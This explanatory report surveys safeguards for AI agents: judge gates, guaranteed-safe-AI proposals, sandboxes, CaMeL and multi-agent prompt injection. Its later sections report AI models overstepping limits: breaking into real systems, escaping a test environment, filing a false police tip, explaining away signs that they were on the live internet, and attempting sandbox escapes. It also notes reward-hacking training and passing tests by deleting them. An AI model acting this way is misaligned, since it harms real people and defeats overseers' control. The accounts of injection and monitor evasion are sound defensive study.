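The harm to useful work was clearest in the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 trials. No attack succeeded there even without a gate, yet the 3B judge blocked 85% of the calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. Gemma-2-9B, which had done fairly well on the written examples, did not significantly reduce attacks in either of the two groups of tasks where Ray tried it.

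### Violations that appear after a block

In another run, Ray compared the same 389 task-attack combinations with and without each gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it, so that gate seemed to cause nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

A block can cause a violation because it changes what the agent does next. If the gate stops an email containing a customer's address, the agent may rewrite the message, split it in two or choose another tool, and the judge may let one of these attempts through. If a judge missed 5% of forbidden emails and its misses were independent, an agent that kept rewording one would have a better than even chance of getting it through within 14 attempts.

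Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof of this effect, but some of them may have succeeded by chance. Across these 389 combinations, 45 attacks succeeded against the agent without a gate in the first experiment and 38 in the second, although the set-up was meant to be the same.

The theoretical point does not depend on these counts. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until they are blocked. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The two look the same in recordings made without a gate, so nobody can use those recordings to predict how well a gate will perform. The formula for R has the same weakness, since it assumes that q stays the same after a block. An exact rule such as the daily cap avoids this problem because it holds on every attempt.

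### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Few of the harms people fear from advanced AI are as easy to define as a transfer limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to obtain guarantees about harm itself. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
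2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a simulator that a neural network has learned from data, a set of causal models that experts have checked, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. The specification might range from a few hand-written rules to a complete account of what humans want.

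The proposal also includes runtime assurance. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a simpler specification takes over if they don't.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its model, and small modelling errors add up over many steps, just as a judge's misses do. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

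### Doubts about the model and the specification

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proof did not address the other 80%.

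Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most important threats. One proposed application is a DNA-synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything harmful, which would require modeling how DNA products affect the human body. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. For misinformation, the designers would not know whose mind to model, since a chatbot's answer could reach anyone.

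The programmer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Bensalem and colleagues note that shields, the tables of permitted actions used with learned policies, require the environment's dynamics to be known, which is not the case for language-model agents. The researchers therefore settle for limits on the probability of failure instead of proofs.

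Harm is also hard to define, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the listener and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a capable AI may then find actions that satisfy the measure and still do harm. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specifying correct behaviour through rules and data are fundamental, not just practical.

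### What the proposal's defenders answer

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not overstated. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last argument is weaker than the others because it shows at most that the AI has a good model, which people may be unable to check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable.

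Nora Ammann, a co-author, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Similarly, a DNA-synthesis machine could refuse to make any virus with a protein that might let it enter human cells, without having to simulate a human body.

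Ammann acknowledges that such a cautious test would also block some useful gene therapies. Dickson had pointed out that DNA can do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it directly into a cell, and a test for cell entry would not cover those.

For an AI clever enough to manipulate people, Ammann also suggests having the verifier prove that an answer is both correct and the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it cannot hide a message in the answer. This could work for a mathematical problem with one solution, but it would not suit the assistant in Ray's example, because an email has no single correct wording.

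The two sides are closer on language than the titles of their articles suggest. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety and considers the approach unpromising for chatbots. The approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a comment on the article, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates choose such closed domains when discussing feasibility but speak of AI in general when arguing for the method's importance. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

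A runtime monitor can still be useful after a safety limit has been proved, because the model used in the proof may be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far when he also writes that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The load limit on the X-62A was proved for a simplified model, and the aircraft still exceeded it slightly, an error that a monitor can detect. But the monitor also needs a safe backup when it detects such an error, and a general-purpose agent in the middle of a task may not have one.

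### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) led first by Dalrymple and later by Ammann. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that such AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its modelling and verification tools. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids,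 water systems and other infrastructure.

There is good evidence that verification works for software of this kind. HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, put verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. The work was slow and expensive, but AI could make it much cheaper. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but would come too late to help with models and specifications, and the part about proofs has held up well.

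The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" and focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its later goals still include systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has not yet produced a guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

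As AI takes over finding proofs, errors in the specification matter more, because a proof based on the wrong rule certifies the wrong behaviour. Language models cannot yet be trusted to write the rules by themselves. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Ammann's plan therefore includes tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples, so they can correct a specification before anyone relies on the proof.

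## Sandboxes and permissions for general-purpose agents

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. Coding agents need one because they write and run their own programs. A gate on tool calls checks only the command that starts such a program, and it blocks only the kinds of action that somebody anticipated. A sandbox also covers actions that nobody anticipated, as long as they have to pass through the operating system.

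### A geofence for files and addresses

A sandbox tests whether a file lies inside a permitted folder or an address is on a list, while a drone geofence tests whether a point lies inside a polygon. If an agent may write only in `/work/shop`, then `/work/shop/cart.py` is inside the boundary and `/home/ana/notes.txt` is outside. Because one file can have several names, the system must first work out which file a name refers to, but after that there are no borderline cases.

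The test requires no knowledge of the agent's purpose. The operating system blocks changes to Ana's notes whether the agent has misread its instructions, run a faulty script or obeyed a command that an attacker planted on a web page. The wording of the command doesn't matter, because every way of deleting a folder ends in a request to the operating system. Any programs the command starts inherit the same limits, according to Jiangren's training guide *Claude Code Sandboxing*.

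A sandbox has an advantage over a geofence because its boundary can lie exactly at the limit. A refused file request changes nothing, whereas a drone keeps travelling after its motors stop, so NASA's Safeguard has to act some distance before the fence. If the system checks every operation and refuses those outside the permitted set, no sequence of operations can include a forbidden one, regardless of its length or who chose it.

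This guarantee holds only if every operation passes through the check, the list of permissions is right, and the agent can't change the check or the list. It also covers only access, so an agent can still do a lot of harm with files and addresses it is allowed to use.

### One request through the checks

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to upgrade her shop website's date library, run the tests and upload the result. The sandbox lets the agent read and write in `/work/shop` and reach the package registry, a public server that distributes the library. A small program outside the sandbox holds the access token for Ana's code repository and uploads only to one branch.

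| Operation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start the installation command | Permission rule | Allowed |
| Download the library from the registry | Network | Allowed |
| Save it in `/work/shop` | File | Allowed |
| The library's installer tries to read Ana's login keys | File | Refused |
| The installer tries to contact an unknown server | Network | Refused, or Ana decides |
| Upload the finished change | Credential | The outside program adds the token, for this branch only |

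OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment. Credentials such as tokens are therefore safest outside that environment, where the agent never holds them and so cannot leak them.

The file and network checks depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as login keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

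None of these checks shows whether the upgrade is any good. The agent could make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail, and every operation would still be within the boundary.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, both enforce sandbox limits through the operating system. On Linux, Claude Code uses a program called bubblewrap to isolate files and a relay to send network traffic through a proxy that checks each destination. An optional filter blocks another channel that programs on the same computer can use to communicate. Anthropic says users can test the sandbox by having the agent try to create a file in a folder where it should not be able to write. If the file appears, the sandbox may be off or incomplete.

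Without a sandbox, the agent has to ask the user before each risky command. People who click "approve" again and again pay less attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84% in testing, according to Claude Almanac, a guide that draws on Anthropic's own account. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful operations the sandbox stopped.

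OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts with network access off and can usually write only in the current project. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it does not ask. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the file and network limits, so if a user combines it with `never`, Codex can act outside the project and use the network without asking.

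The cloud version of Codex runs in isolated containers. A setup phase can use the network to install the software the task needs, and the agent starts work afterwards. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it permits only the two restricted sandbox modes. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI also lets a second agent review some of these approvals in place of the user. This saves the user time, but permission to cross the boundary then depends on a model's judgement, which can miss violations just as it can with any other judged rule.

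### CaMeL restricts where data may flow

A sandbox checks permissions separately. If an assistant may read its user's documents and may send email, it can also email the documents to a stranger. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits what such text can cause. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three components:

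1. A privileged language model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. A quarantined language model, which cannot use tools, processes outside data, for example by summarising a document.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which data each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

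If the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to Sam, the program might be:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email(to="sam@example.com", body=summary)
```

If an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to forward them elsewhere, that instruction can distort the summary, but it cannot add a second email, because the program was complete before either model saw the notes. Outside data can at most select between branches already in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

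The policy covers attacks that work within the plan. A typical one allows an email only if the recipient may read everything that went into it:

recipient ∈ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

where d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of data behind the message and R(d) is the set of people who may read d. If Sam and Lee may read the notes but the summary also uses a salary table that only Lee may read, the intersection contains only Lee, and the interpreter blocks the email to Sam. The test is exact, provided that the lists of readers are correct. It does not stop Sam from receiving a false summary.

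*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Ray used for his gates, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest, and CaMeL's security as much better than that of methods that mark untrusted text or surround it with reminders.

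Part of that drawback follows from the design. The privileged model must plan before it sees any data, so it cannot write a fixed program for a request such as "do whatever this email asks". Somebody must also define the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any because the results would otherwise have depended on an arbitrary choice.

### When one agent instructs another

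CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but many systems now have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator had to get job applicants' information from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

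The first two agents ran their programs unchanged. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model treated the instruction as trusted and added the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, this weakness exists in every such system that has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

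Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so that the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest of the five language models tested.

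The 0.2% figure understates the weakness because it is an average over all the benchmark's attacks, whereas an attacker who knows about the gap between agents would target that gap every time.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

A sandbox enforces whatever permissions it is given, including mistaken ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic found three such incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

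Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers meant the model to stay within the exercise, but they had deliberately given it access to the whole internet, which was then AISI's standard practice. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

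Even a correctly configured sandbox can have a flaw in its own software. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for retrieving web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

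These cases involved different kinds of boundary. The limits on the retrieval tool were part of the agent's own software. The token and fee requirements protected somebody else's data, and a sandbox that permits a connection to a website leaves that protection to the website's owner. The intended boundary for the form was mainly a matter of judgement, since submitting it uses the same connection as reading the page.

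Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, it submitted an online Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. A network rule could have prevented the false tip only by blocking the site or all form submissions, including harmless ones. The permission to use random live websites was too broad for a task that let the model choose what to do there.

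The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in the summer. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

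Anthropic also cut internet access for all its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, as Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported. This is like drawing a much smaller geofence. It prevents incidents like the police tip, but Anthropic can no longer test how its models behave on the live web.

### Faulty controllers and agents that seek another route

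A capable agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to its goal and try something its designers did not foresee. Aircraft controllers fail in many ways, but they do not search for gaps in their monitors. The F-16 student over Arizona, for example, had fainted and was not trying to evade Auto GCAS.

A small gap in a sandbox matters more with an agent that keeps trying new actions than with a faulty program. Suppose a sandbox should block 10,000 addresses but a mistake leaves one of them open. A faulty program that contacts one of these addresses at random has a one in 10,000 chance of getting through, while an agent that keeps trying new ones will eventually get through. A long record of safe operation with faulty programs is therefore weak evidence of how the sandbox would perform with such an agent.

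The runtime assurance guarantee holds even for a hostile controller, but only if the controller cannot alter the monitor. An aircraft's neural network cannot edit the terrain map, but a coding agent's sandbox is made of the same kinds of files, settings and programs that the agent works with.

Control engineering has a milder version of the problem. The simulated docking policies that trained with a monitor learned to fly too fast and let the monitor slow them down. They adapted over many training runs, while a general-purpose agent can look for alternatives within a single task.

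Claude's behaviour in the summer incidents was closer to recklessness than sabotage. Anthropic's preliminary investigation found that the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to solve the exercise. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. But Anthropic reports that the models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or concealed evidence, and sometimes tried to stop.

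Training can make this tendency much stronger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations where another language model supplied the results of every tool call, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

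Such behaviour appears to be rare in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports that the company's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, found attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. A million responses could still include nearly 100 attempts, plus any that the monitoring missed.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because an agent that carries on after a block can keep searching for a way out.

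The classifier relies on judgment, so it can miss an attempt. Using it during training could also teach a model to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified the training version to reduce that incentive.

The company also asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to finish it. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access, since that may be false.

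Before an evaluation, testers should also have the model examine its sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This comes closer than ordinary use to showing what a determined agent could do. It can reveal only gaps the current model can find, so testers would have to repeat it for each more capable successor.
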